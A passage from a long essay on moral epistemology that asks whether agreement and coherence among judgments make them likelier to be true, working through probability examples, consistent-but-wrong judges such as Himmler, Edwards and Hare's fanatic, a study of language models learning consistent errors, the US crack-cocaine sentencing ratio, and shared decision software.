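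Hayward's argument casts doubt on coherence, in particular on giving up a judgment because it spoils an otherwise simple theory, but not on test-retest stability or invariance. A judge who says on Monday that Maria must pay, and on Thursday that she need not, has given contradictory final verdicts rather than discovered two competing reasons. Hayward's argument does not excuse that contradiction, because it leaves room for the view that there is always one thing a person ought to do.

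Hayward agrees that people's moral views have improved as they have become more coherent. He attributes this to the practical advantages of coherent views, which make it easier to decide what to do, explain oneself to others and live without constant guilt. This account suits philosophers who think that calling a moral view true is a way of endorsing it, or that morality is a tool for living together. He leaves open whether his argument also works against other kinds of realism, and challenges their defenders to say why moral truth should be free of conflict.

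A realist could argue from the same history that coherence has led to moral truth and will probably do so again. Scientists can argue this way for simplicity because they have often been able to check a simple theory by its predictions. To argue this way in ethics, the realist would need a way to tell that the revised moral views were truer without relying on those views.

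## When does agreement among judgments make them likelier to be true?

The usual argument that coherent beliefs are more often true than incoherent ones comes from an example in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946) by the philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same detailed story. Each witness alone gives little reason to believe the story, but their agreement would be very unlikely if it were false, because there are very many other false stories each could have told.

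Suppose one of 100 people stole Tom's bicycle. Each witness names the thief correctly one time in ten, and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. If one witness names Steve, the probability that Steve did it is 10 per cent. If a second independently names him, the probability rises to 55 per cent, and if a third does too, it rises to 93 per cent.

Lewis thought this works only if each witness has some credibility to begin with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Laurence BonJour drew a bolder conclusion from the same example in 1985, when he was defending the view that coherence justifies beliefs. He claimed that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required" as long as the witnesses are independent.

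### Ten sources and one claim

Agreement on a claim that is simply true or false is less striking than agreement on a detailed story, because there is only one way to be wrong. Suppose there is a rumour in the dog-sitting circle that Maria had already accepted the well-paid shift when she promised to look after Tom's dog. Before anyone speaks, the probability that this is true is 0.1. Ten members then affirm it, and each had a 60 per cent chance of doing so if it is true and 40 per cent if it is false.

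The odds start at 1 to 9. By Bayes's theorem, each independent affirmation multiplies them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ten affirmations multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the odds become about 6.4 to 1 and the probability 0.87. If nine members just repeated the first, only one affirmation counts, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 9 and the probability to 0.14.

| How the ten sources came to affirm the claim | Probability that it is true |
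|---|---|
| Independently, 60% likely if true and 40% if false | 0.87 |
| One as above, and nine copied the first | 0.14 |
| Independently, equally likely whether true or false | 0.10 |
| Independently, 40% likely if true and 60% if false | 0.002 |

The ten members agree equally well in every row. How much evidence their agreement provides depends on how they reached it and how reliable each member is.

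### Independence and initial credibility

Independence here means what philosophers call conditional independence. Two reports are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning that one person affirmed it does not change the probability that the other did. Such reports can still be related. Before anyone in the circle speaks, the chance that a given member will affirm the rumour is 42 per cent. After one member affirms it, the chance that another will is 42.9 per cent, because the rumour is now slightly more likely to be true. Olsson (2002) adds in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that if one witness slightly influences another, their agreement still supports the claim, but less strongly.

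Lewis explained why some independence is necessary. Without it, unreliable witnesses would serve the truth by meeting beforehand to make their stories match.

His other condition, initial credibility, means that each report on its own raises the probability of what it affirms. The third row of the table shows what happens without it. If a source is equally likely to affirm a claim whether it is true or false, each affirmation multiplies the odds by 1, so even ten of them leave the odds unchanged. Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that BonJour's claim fails for witnesses who report the same thing, and Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who report different things. If we accept these definitions, agreement makes a claim more probable only when the individual reports have some credibility of their own.

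Huemer later rejected the definitions and showed that, under weaker ones, agreement between witnesses with no individual credibility can raise the probability of what they report, though he did not show that it must.

In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) accepts the theorem but disputes the lesson philosophers have drawn from it. One night he saw a curious shadow in his toddler's bedroom. The next day the boy said something like "snake", and a few days later his six-year-old daughter said, "Oh, it's a snake." His children often pretended there were animals around, so neither remark alone would have worried him. Together with the shadow, they made him search the room, where he found a snake. Poston concludes that learning that several pieces of information fit together can make each one relevant when it was not before, so reports need not affect a person's confidence separately before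 they can do so together.

A critic could answer that the shadow and the remarks were always slightly more likely in a house with a snake, and that Poston noticed this only when they came together. Either way, his inference worked because snakes can cause shadows and children's remarks. A similar argument from agreeing moral judgments needs a reason to think that people are more likely to make those judgments when they are true. If moral facts have no effects, as the realists Hayward criticises believe, that reason must be something other than moral facts causing the judgments.

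### More coherent but less probable

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less likely to be true. In their example, a detective believes that a Mr Dunnit had a motive for murder, that several credible witnesses claim to have seen him commit it, and that another credible witness claims to have seen him two hundred miles away at the time. She then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the last witness mistook for him. Her beliefs now fit together much better. But she has added a belief that the others did not imply, so her beliefs are less likely to all be true than before.

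Merricks (1995) replied in *On Behalf of the Coherentist* that even if the coherence of a whole system justifies each belief in it, we need not judge the link between coherence and truth at the level of the system. Adding the twin to the story may make it more likely that Dunnit is the murderer, even though the longer story has more parts that could be false.

Luc Bovens and Olsson found a deeper problem in 2002. Klein and Warfield compared the probabilities of the claims themselves, when they should have compared the probabilities given that somebody had reported them. Suppose Tweety is an animal picked at random from a group of 100: one penguin, one other flightless bird, 48 birds that fly, and 50 non-birds that cannot fly. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. Each informant independently affirms a claim 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per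 cent if it is false. The probability that Jane and Carl are both right is 7.5 per cent. If Rick, who is equally reliable, then says that Tweety is a penguin, the probability that all three are right is 13.6 per cent.

Before anyone spoke, the three claims together were less probable than the first two (1 per cent versus 2 per cent), as Klein and Warfield's reasoning implies. With Rick's report, the three together become more probable than the first two were without it, because his report supports all three claims.

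Moral judges sometimes add claims only to make their beliefs cohere. Suppose a judge believes that people should pay for the harm their broken promises cause, and also that Maria owes Tom nothing. The judge could reconcile these beliefs by assuming that Tom privately told Maria not to worry about the dog. If nobody has reported this conversation, the longer story is less likely to be true than the pair of beliefs it reconciles. If Tom's sister says she overheard it, the longer story may be more likely than the pair. Daniels's requirement that background theories have support of their own likewise stops a judge from treating an invented reconciliation as evidence.

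### The impossibility results

A stronger objection applies even when Lewis's conditions are met. A more coherent set of claims can be less likely to be true than a less coherent one, even if the sources are independent, have some initial credibility and are equally reliable.

To prove this, philosophers needed to define "more coherent". One measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. It equals 1 whenever witnesses say exactly the same thing. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities, so agreement on a more specific claim scores higher. Two witnesses who both accuse Steve score higher than two who both say that Steve, Martin or David did it. Other measures are more complicated, and philosophers have not settled on one.

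Bovens and Hartmann showed in 2003 that the choice of measure makes no difference, because for some pairs of sets, which set is more probable depends on how reliable the sources are. In a simple example, each set contains three claims, and a different source affirms each one.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 0% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 90% |
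| All three false | 60% | 0% |
| Probability that all are true, after sources that are 60% likely to affirm a true claim and 40% a false one | 20.9% | 20.0% |
| The same, after sources that are 90% likely to affirm a true claim and 10% a false one | 74.5% | 90.0% |

Good sources seldom make one mistake and very seldom make two. If the claims in the first set are not all true, a single mistake may explain why all three sources affirmed them, whereas the second set would need two. Agreement among good sources therefore supports the second set more strongly. Poor sources make mistakes so often that the first set's 60 per cent chance of needing three mistakes matters more, so their agreement supports the first set slightly more strongly.

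A measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of the claims cannot take the reliability of the sources into account. Whether it ranks one set of claims above the other or ranks them equally, the ranking is the same for good and poor sources, so it will be wrong for at least one kind.

Olsson reached a similar conclusion in 2005 with a different argument. He considered two witnesses who make the same claim and may or may not be reliable, and he let the initial probability of the claim vary. He proved that any measure of coherence that gives different scores in such cases will sometimes give the higher score to the case where the claim is less probable. An earlier example from Bovens and Olsson shows why the initial probability matters. Two witnesses who agree that a dog died of witchcraft tell a more coherent story than one who blames cancer and another who blames pneumonia.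 But the dog is more likely to have died of both diseases than of witchcraft.

Critics have questioned each of the assumptions. Huemer rejects the definition of independence and doubts that coherence depends only on the content of the reports. Others object to what the proofs hold fixed. Bovens and Hartmann held fixed both the reliability of the sources and the initial probability of the whole set, while Olsson held fixed only reliability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this last objection may defeat itself, because holding enough fixed would make coherence a guide to truth by definition.

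### Coherence as a rule of thumb

The impossibility results show that greater coherence does not always mean a higher probability of truth, but it may usually do so. Staffan Angere tested this with computer simulations and found that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was the more probable one in most cases. Another of his papers, *Coherence as a heuristic* (2008), compares the measures as rules of thumb for people with partial knowledge. For people who know very little, the measures worked about equally well, and so did going by the claims' initial probability. Coherence is therefore a usable guide in such cases, but no better than this much simpler rule.

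Hartmann and Trpin are more hopeful in *Why Coherence Matters*. They propose a new measure of coherence that tracks truth better than other measures, and argue that coherence is probably the best guide people have when they lack more direct evidence. People who disagree about ethics are often in that position, since they have no independent way to check who is right. But the best available guide can still be a poor one, and these results assume that the sources have some credibility and that no hidden common cause explains their agreement.

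Coherence is also a risky rule of thumb for deciding which evidence to count. *Coherence Based Evidence Filtering* discusses the tendency to discount evidence that would disrupt the coherence of one's beliefs, which psychologists associate with confirmation bias. Suppose a judge has ten independent intuitions about a principle with an initial probability of 0.1, and each intuition is as reliable as the members of the dog-sitting circle. If six favour the principle and four oppose it, the probability rises to 0.20. If the judge dismisses the four as confused and counts only the six, the probability seems to be 0.56, but the six agree perfectly only because the judge removed the intuitions that disagreed.

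It is safer to draw conclusions from conflict among judgments than from agreement. If several judgments conflict, that is often a good reason to look at them again, whatever the right measure of coherence turns out to be.

### What would make moral intuitions independent?

For moral claims, the witnesses are people's intuitions. They are conditionally independent if, once we know whether an act is wrong, learning that one person condemns it doesn't help us predict whether another will. The intuitions of people in a close religious community may be far from independent. If nine of them think divorce is wrong, the tenth very likely does too, whether or not divorce is wrong. Even judgments that come spontaneously, without inference or discussion, may have a common cause, as Olsson notes about spontaneous beliefs in general.

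Even a small chance that judgments have a common cause can greatly weaken the evidence that their agreement provides. Suppose ten people affirm a moral claim with an initial probability of 0.1. There is a one in 100 chance that their shared upbringing would have led them all to affirm it whether or not it was true. Otherwise they judge independently, and as before, each has a 60 per cent chance of affirming the claim if it is true and a 40 per cent chance if it is false. Their unanimity raises the claim's probability to only 0.15, compared with 0.87 if a common cause were impossible. Even if the chance of a common cause is one in 1,000, unanimity raises the probability to only 0.41.

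Ten mediocre independent judges seldom agree. Even if the claim is true, all ten will affirm it only about six times in 1,000. When they do all affirm it, the shared upbringing is a much better explanation than ten separate successes, and the probability that it dictated their answers rises from 1 per cent to about 94 per cent. A split vote can therefore be better evidence than a unanimous one. If six of the ten had affirmed the claim and four had denied it, the upbringing could not have dictated all their answers, and the probability that the claim is true would be 20 per cent.

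Agreement that has a common cause can still be evidence if the cause is itself connected with the truth. Pupils of a wise teacher may all be right because she was, but their agreement counts as one report, and its weight depends on how reliable she was. Similarly, if evolution disposed nearly everyone to condemn cheats, the agreement of many societies on this point is closer to one report than to many. Its weight depends on how closely morality is connected with the cooperation that evolution favoured, which is another form of the input objection.

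Judgments can be more or less independent, and some causes of dependence, such as reading cases in the same order, are easy to remove. Upbringing is harder to vary, but agreement between people from societies with little contact is stronger evidence than agreement between neighbours. It is stronger still if their interests differ, or if some of them condemn a practice that benefits them. Agreement is also stronger evidence when people reach the same verdict in different ways, as when one reacts to the case and another applies a principle she accepted because of unrelated cases. A shared human psychology still influences all of these judgments.

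Repeated answers from one language model are clearly dependent. Like Dora's and Emil's verdicts, they are independent once the tendency on a given case is fixed, but not given only the truth, because the same tendency produced them all. Ten agreeing answers are therefore mainly evidence of what the model tends to say. Agreement among ten different models is better evidence of the truth, but weaker than agreement among ten independent judges if the models learned from much the same text.

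### A language model that learned from consistent errors

Language models learn from text that contains both true and false statements on the same subjects. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether a model favours the correct answers, and whether this depends on how the wrong answers are related to one another. He used mathematics, where he could be certain which answers were right.

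Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to each type of problem, making them consistent with one another. He then compared the probability a model assigned to the correct solution with the total it assigned to all the wrong ones his error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would assign the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent.

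The largest model in this set, with 86 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent of the probability when the alternative contained random errors, and 48.8 per cent when the alternative followed the coherent false rule. The second figure doesn't mean that the model preferred the false rule, because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average, which makes them more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the figure was 49.3 per cent. In a related test, models tended to prefer the more frequent answer. When the coherent false rule supplied 60 per cent of the solutions, models preferred its answer to the correct one in 72 per cent of comparisons. When it supplied 80 per cent, they did so in 90 per cent.

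Agreement among judgments is like agreement among witnesses, which is stronger evidence when the witnesses are independent than when they share a source. Random errors do not support one another, so a model can become slightly more accurate by favouring answers that follow a rule. But if someone applies a false rule consistently, a model can learn it as easily as the true one, and nothing in the text marks it as false.

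The preference for correct answers over random errors was small. In this experiment, models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters showed none, although Krestnikov's measure understates any preference in models that small. A second set of mathematical texts gave nearly the same result at 86 million parameters, with 59.4 per cent against random errors and 50.1 per cent against a coherent rule. Models of a different design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, gave 54.5 to 56.8 per cent against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7 per cent against a coherent rule.

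Krestnikov has withdrawn several claims from the first version of his paper. In that version, he compared each correct solution with one wrong solution at a time, as earlier research did. On that test, a model that gives the truth only half the probability can seem to prefer it, merely because the other half is divided among several errors. With the new measure, he no longer claims that the preference for truth exists at every size, that it grows with the complexity of the false rule, or that models favour coherent errors over correct answers.

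In one exception that he cannot explain, a single false rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem and the rest of the working was correct. The 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution 55.6 per cent of the time, so the consistency of an error did not always keep the model from the right answer.

The precise figures all come from mathematics. In a rougher test, Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme, so that "France" always became "Japan", and the models again showed no preference for the originals. He makes no claim about commercial models, which are far larger, and he did not test moral claims. Moral errors in real text are also seldom as uniform as one false rule applied to every problem, so it is unclear how many would be as hard for a model to reject.

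## Can a thoroughly consistent judge be badly wrong?

A person can apply a false moral rule as consistently as a true one, and the resulting errors will not contradict one another. Philosophers have studied real and imagined judges of this kind to find out what, if anything, is wrong with them besides their conclusions.

### Himmler, Edwards and Huckleberry Finn

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, compares a Nazi leader, an eighteenth-century theologian and a boy in a novel. All three have what he calls a bad morality, meaning principles he deeply disapproves of. He admits he cannot prove his own morality is better and relies on his readers to agree with him, so his standard of accuracy is other people's considered verdicts.

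Bennett argues from Heinrich Himmler's speeches that Himmler, who commanded the SS and its concentration camps, did have a morality. Himmler told a group of SS generals that carrying out mass murder while remaining "decent fellows" was a glorious achievement. He thought it weak to be overcome by feeling for the victims, but he did not want his men to stop feeling altogether. He told his physician that the suffering of the Jews would be a great burden to him, and he had nausea and stomach convulsions, which the physician blamed on a division in Himmler's mind.

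Himmler's verdicts were consistent with his principles, and they stayed the same for years even though he had a strong motive to change them. His sympathies opposed his verdicts, but Bennett does not count sympathy as a moral judgment. It is a feeling for someone in distress, which a good person must sometimes resist too, as when a mother hands a screaming child to the doctor.

The theologian Jonathan Edwards seems to have felt no conflict between his principles and his feelings. He preached that everyone deserves to suffer in hell forever and that God spares some people arbitrarily. He argued that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime, and that any crime against God is infinitely bad because God is infinitely excellent, so an infinite punishment is deserved. He added that the saints in heaven will feel no pity when they see the damned, because they will know that pity would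 be out of place. His principles, his verdicts and the feelings he recommended all agree, yet Bennett calls his morality worse than Himmler's.

Anyone who rejects Edwards's conclusion has to reject one of his premises, perhaps the claim that a crime's badness increases without limit as its victim's excellence increases. Edwards could search his views for contradictions without coming to doubt that premise. If a critic objected that, on Edwards's view, a white lie deserves as much punishment as a murder, Edwards could answer that some eternal punishments are more painful than others. That would make his theory more coherent without sparing anyone eternal punishment.

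Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, does better than either man by failing to live up to his principles. Huck has helped his friend Jim escape from slavery. He believes he has wronged Jim's owner, and he sets out in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he says "He's white", and afterwards he blames himself for not having "the spunk of a rabbit". Bennett points out that every reason Huck can think of favours turning Jim in, and that only his feelings oppose it. Huck never revises his judgement that he ought to have turned Jim in, but he was right not to.

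If the usual verdict on a yes-or-no question is wrong, a judge must depart from it to be right. This doesn't make Huck a reliable judge. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, objects that Bennett overlooks the end of the novel, where Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free Jim from a cabin but keep him there for three weeks as a game. They hide a piece of a candlestick in his food, which damages his teeth, and fill the cabin with rats that bite him. Huck shows no concern. Even on the raft, he feels sorry for the unknown man who owns Jim's children, not for the children.

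Clarke concludes that Huck's principles often shape his sympathies, so his sympathies can't reliably check those principles. This matters because Bennett advises using sympathy as such a check. Bennett's example is the poet Wilfred Owen, who saw men die in the First World War and then gave up the principle that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always override principle, and he values principles because they protect people when their sympathies fail. If Clarke is right, the check works best for someone like Owen, whose experience was strong enough to produce feelings that his principles had not prepared him for.

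### Imagined judges without a hidden flaw

Critics can always suspect a real person of an unnoticed contradiction or a false belief. Some philosophers have therefore imagined judges who have neither.

R. M. Hare's *Freedom and Reason* (1963) contains the best-known example of a consistent judge who is badly wrong. Hare held that anyone who makes a moral judgment is committed to the same judgment in every relevantly similar case, including cases in which they are the victim. He imagines showing a Nazi who thinks that Jews should die convincing evidence that the Nazi and his wife were born to Jewish parents. Most Nazis would then abandon their principle or look for an excuse. Hare calls a Nazi a fanatic if he replies that the guards should take him and his family to the camp.

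The fanatic cares more about an ideal, such as a society without Jews, than about anyone's interests, including his own. His verdict would therefore stay the same if he changed places with his victim. This is a demanding test of invariance, and people often propose it as a safeguard against partiality. The fanatic passes it because he is impartial.

Allan Gibbard goes further in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). He imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula knows all the facts, reasons without error and has no aims or beliefs that conflict with that desire. Unlike Kelly and McGrath's random killer, who believes that morality requires his killings, Caligula needs no such belief, because his coherent judgments are about what he has reason to do.

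In 2009, Sharon Street discussed a family of such characters in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, calling them ideally coherent eccentrics. The title refers to a man Derek Parfit imagined, who cares about his pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he never cares what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day.

Whether a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is consistent depends on what happens when Tuesday comes. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes Street's first reading, in which his preferences change at midnight and he regrets having arranged a painful operation for that day. He may be coherent at every moment, but he lacks test-retest stability, since he gives one verdict about the operation on Monday and the opposite verdict on Tuesday. If he instead stays indifferent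 throughout Tuesday, his verdicts are stable, but it is unclear whether he is in agony, because agony normally includes minding the pain very much.

Street uses details like these to argue that a fully coherent eccentric would be a very strange creature. Readers who find the man obviously mistaken may be picturing an ordinary person, whose many other attitudes would conflict with his indifference.

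### False beliefs and unfinished reflection

One reply to these cases is that the judges have not reached wide reflective equilibrium. Their judgments fit together only because they lack facts, or have not seriously considered the alternatives.

The reply works well against the example of Himmler. His policy depended on false beliefs about race and about the supposed threat from Jews. Correcting those beliefs would have made his outlook less coherent until he gave up much of the policy. The standard of accuracy here is ideal reflection, so Himmler was coherent but far from the verdicts he would have reached with full information.

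It works less well against Edwards. No experiment would have shown him that God does not punish sinners, or that the badness of a crime doesn't depend on the excellence of its victim. A defender of wide equilibrium can say that Edwards should have given more weight to rival theories and to ordinary pity. But he was a capable philosopher who knew that other people pitied the damned, and he could explain why he thought they should not.

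The reply fails against the imagined judges, because their inventors gave them all the facts. Hare tried to extend it in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He argued that anyone who fully imagines what another person's suffering is like will acquire an equally strong preference not to suffer that way in that person's place. An informed fanatic must therefore weigh his ideal against preferences as strong as those of all his victims combined, and can keep his view only if his devotion to the ideal is stronger. Hare accepted that such a fanatic would be right, though he thought that no such person was ever likely to exist.

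Hare's argument assumes that anyone who understands another person's suffering must acquire a preference against it. Gibbard describes a Caligula who does not respond this way. He may know exactly how his victims feel, and that knowledge may be what he enjoys.

The reply also doesn't help anyone find out whether an actual judge is accurate, because tests of consistency don't measure how much the judge knows.

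### Would full coherence rule these views out?

Christine Korsgaard and Michael Smith give a bolder reply, that a judge who was coherent all the way down could not hold such views.

Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that anyone who acts for reasons must value something, and that people's reasons come from how they think of themselves, for example as a parent or a member of a profession. People can give up any one of these identities, but they need some identity to act at all, because they are human beings who act for reasons. Anyone who values anything must therefore value their own humanity. She then argued that reasons, like the meanings of words, are by nature shareable, so a person cannot treat their own humanity as a source of reasons without treating everyone else's the same way. If so, Caligula contradicts himself whenever he tortures somebody.

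Street doubts that moral conclusions, such as the condemnation of Caligula, follow from the mere fact of valuing something. Walden describes the dispute as one about whether the correctness of a person's values could rest on "practical reason as such", a capacity that is the same in everyone who acts for reasons, or on what differs from person to person. Korsgaard needs the shared capacity to be enough to show that Caligula's values are wrong.

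The last step is the weakest. Caligula can agree that his own humanity gives him reasons and that other people's humanity gives them reasons. He can understand their reasons perfectly. It does not follow that their reasons are reasons for him, unless he accepts that reasons are shareable in Korsgaard's strong sense. If he rejects that claim, he seems to be disagreeing with a philosophical theory, not contradicting himself.

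Smith's version, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), is that a claim about what someone has reason to do is a claim about what all fully rational people would want done in that situation. Fully rational people have all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that are as coherent and unified as possible. Anyone who makes such a claim is therefore predicting that these people would all agree. Smith describes a successful criminal who sees no reason to care about his victims, and calls him intellectually arrogant for sticking to his opinion when almost everyone who has thought about the matter disagrees.

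That is a fair complaint against a real criminal, who has no good reason to think he reasons better than everybody else, but it is weaker against Caligula. If Smith's prediction is right, a coherent Caligula is impossible. If it is wrong, then by Smith's own account nobody has the reasons he was trying to describe, and there are no moral facts for anyone to be accurate about. Either way, Smith can't say that a coherent Caligula exists and is mistaken. The prediction is also hard to test. Freivogel's simulated reasoners agreed more after reflection than before, but some differences remained, and their starting points were far less strange than Caligula's.

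Both philosophers still treat ideal reflection as the standard, but they claim that it leads everyone to much the same moral conclusions. Even if they are right, a judge could pass every existing test of consistency without having taken the steps that Korsgaard thinks lead to respect for other people. Those tests check only whether a judge's verdicts contradict each other, and both philosophers mean far more than that by "coherent."

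### Perhaps the eccentric makes no mistake

Street accepts that there could be an ideally coherent Caligula who values torturing people, and she denies that he would be mistaken. According to her Humean constructivism, a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values together with the non-moral facts. On this view, Caligula has reason to torture people.

On Street's view, other people have every reason, given their values, to condemn a coherent Caligula and to stop him. The view does not imply that they have any reason to help him or respect his choices. Street also thinks human beings are similar enough that almost all of them have strong reasons against cruelty, so an actual torturer is far more likely to be confused about his own values than to be a coherent Caligula. Hopster argues that Humean constructivists can explain the features of moral talk that seem objective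 at least as well as realists can.

Street's reply relies on ideal reflection that starts from the judge's own values. By that standard, a perfectly coherent judge with full information is guaranteed to be accurate, but only because "accurate" now means faithful to the judge's own values. Someone choosing a judge for other people's disputes will want more than that. Tom and Maria would not be reassured to learn that a judge's verdict on their kennel bill followed perfectly from values neither of them shares.

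In *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, Maclure defends a Humean view that gives more weight to the values societies develop together over their history, and he adds a coherence requirement to answer its critics. A standard based on shared history would rule out Caligula's values, which no one else shares. It might not rule out the values of the slave-owning society that formed Huck's conscience, unless its members' other values counted against slavery.

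Gibbard did not conclude that Caligula is right. He holds that to call an action reasonable is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it, so a person who accepts norms against torture can say that it makes no sense for Caligula to torture anyone, however well his attitudes fit together. Gibbard's later theory treats such judgments as plans about what to do. Kurth's *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* discusses how a sensible plan can be incorrect on this theory, for example when a person sensibly trusts someone who turns out to be a bad adviser. On this view too, a coherent judge can be wrong, but the standard of correctness comes from the norms of the person assessing the judge.

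Realists can say more simply that Caligula is wrong because suffering is bad, whatever he thinks about it. Street challenges them to explain how they know they are not in his position, since Caligula and the other eccentrics would be as coherent as any realist. If there is one true morality independent of everyone's attitudes, and many coherent outlooks are possible, she thinks it would take extraordinary luck to have been born with the right one, like winning a lottery.

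A realist can answer that the comparison with a lottery begs the question. Each lottery ticket has the same chance of winning, but nothing shows that each possible morality is equally likely to be true. The view that suffering is bad may be much more plausible than the view that Tuesdays don't matter. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on a moral judgment about which outlooks are plausible, not on coherence, which all the outlooks share.

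### Federal sentencing and the 100-to-1 ratio

The ideally coherent Caligula is hypothetical, but institutions often adopt a rule that makes their verdicts more uniform and some of those verdicts worse. Federal sentencing in the United States was a large example, in which the gain in consistency was measured and one of the rules drew official criticism.

Until the late 1980s, federal judges could usually choose any sentence up to a legal maximum. In 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge published a study in which they sent the same 20 case files to 50 federal judges in and around New York. For one extortion case, the judges' sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Congress responded to evidence of this kind in 1984 by creating the United States Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines took effect in November 1987. Judges then had to rate the seriousness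 of the offence and the offender's criminal record, look up both in a table, and choose a sentence within the narrow range it gave, unless the case was unusual.

James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith measured the effect in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999). They compared judges in the same courthouse, who receive similar caseloads because courts typically assign cases more or less at random. A difference between those judges' average sentences therefore reflects the judges more than the cases. The expected difference between two typical judges fell from 17 per cent, or 4.9 months, in 1986 and 1987 to 11 per cent, or 3.9 months, between 1988 and 1993.

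If the judge's identity is morally irrelevant, this is a real but moderate gain in invariance. Comparing averages cannot detect differences between judges who are equally severe overall but severe in different cases. It also misses discretion that moved to prosecutors, who decide which charges to bring and so which part of the table applies.

One rule in the guidelines concerned crack, a smokable form of cocaine that dealers make by cooking the powder with baking soda and water. In the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986, Congress had set a minimum sentence of five years for trafficking in 500 grams of powder or five grams of crack, and ten years for ten times as much of either. The Commission applied the same 100-to-1 ratio to every quantity in its guidelines. As a result, sentences for dealing in crack were typically three to six times as long as those for the same weight of powder.

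The Commission soon opposed the ratio. In 1995 it proposed treating equal weights of crack and powder equally, but Congress rejected the proposal. In reports to Congress in 2002 and 2007, it found that the penalties exaggerated the harmfulness of crack compared with powder, overstated the seriousness of most crack offences, fell mostly on low-level offenders, and mainly affected minorities. In 2006, more than 80 per cent of federal crack offenders were Black.

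Judges who applied the ratio were correct by the standard of the adopted rule. But the same body of law also required judges to impose a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to punish, deter and protect the public. If the Commission was right about crack, judges who obeyed the ratio broke that requirement in many cases, and did so consistently. The Commission could be wrong, but its opinion rested on more data about federal sentences than anyone else had, and it was criticising a rule in its own guidelines.

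Uniformity also removed the sentences that would have been right by chance or through better judgment. In 1994, Clyde Cahill, a federal judge in St. Louis, sentenced a young man named Edward Clary to four years for a crack offence that carried a minimum of ten. Cahill had concluded that the ratio was racially discriminatory and unconstitutional, but the appeals court reversed his decision. Under the older system, Cahill could have given a lower sentence without striking down a law, and a harsher judge could have given a higher one.

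Suppose the right sentence in a crack cocaine case is five years, and that without a rule one judge would give three years, another five and a third ten. Their squared errors are 4, 0 and 25, an average of about 9.7. If they all gave their average sentence of six years, the squared error would fall to 1. If a rule required them all to give ten years, it would rise to 25. Either change would make the judges perfectly consistent, but the second would also double the correct sentence that one of them would have given, and the offender would lose the chance of coming before that judge and getting the right sentence.

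Later changes restored some discretion and softened the rule. In 2005, in *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Two years later it heard the case of Derrick Kimbrough, whose guideline range for drug and gun offences was 19 to 22.5 years. The trial judge had given him 15 years, noting that the range would have been about eight to nine years if all his cocaine had been powder. The Court held that judges may depart from the guidelines because they disagree with the crack ratio. Congress reduced the ratio to about 18 to 1 in the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010, and in 2018 it allowed people sentenced under the old law to ask for shorter terms. In 2021 the House of Representatives voted to remove the difference, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

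When judges regained discretion, their sentences began to differ more again. Crystal Yang, in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), analysed the sentences of almost 400,000 defendants and found that differences between judges had doubled since *Booker*. After *Kimbrough*, some judges treated crack and powder cocaine alike while others kept to the official ratio. Two people with the same record and the same drugs could therefore receive very different sentences, but the one whose judge treated the two drugs alike had a better chance of a just sentence than either would have had in 1994.

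### One decision system, the same people wronged everywhere

An unjust federal sentencing rule is at least published, so the Sentencing Commission could criticise it and Congress could amend it. When many institutions buy the same decision software, they may all share an error that they didn't choose and can't see.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision does not always wrong the person it affects. An employer who rejects an applicant for an arbitrary reason usually leaves them free to apply to other employers, whose arbitrary reasons will be different. But if every employer relies on one system, a quirk in it can shut the same person out of a whole field of work. They think the moral problem is exclusion on this scale that nobody can justify to the person it harms.

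Employers that use the same software can all reject the same people, even if each employer's error rate stays the same. Suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of suitable applicants, and that 1,000 suitable people apply to all ten. The total is 2,000 wrongful rejections whether or not the employers' mistakes are independent. If they are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is about one in ten million, so almost certainly everyone gets at least one offer. If all ten use the same software and it always gives the same verdict on the same person, 200 people get no offers. An employer could not tell the difference from its own records.

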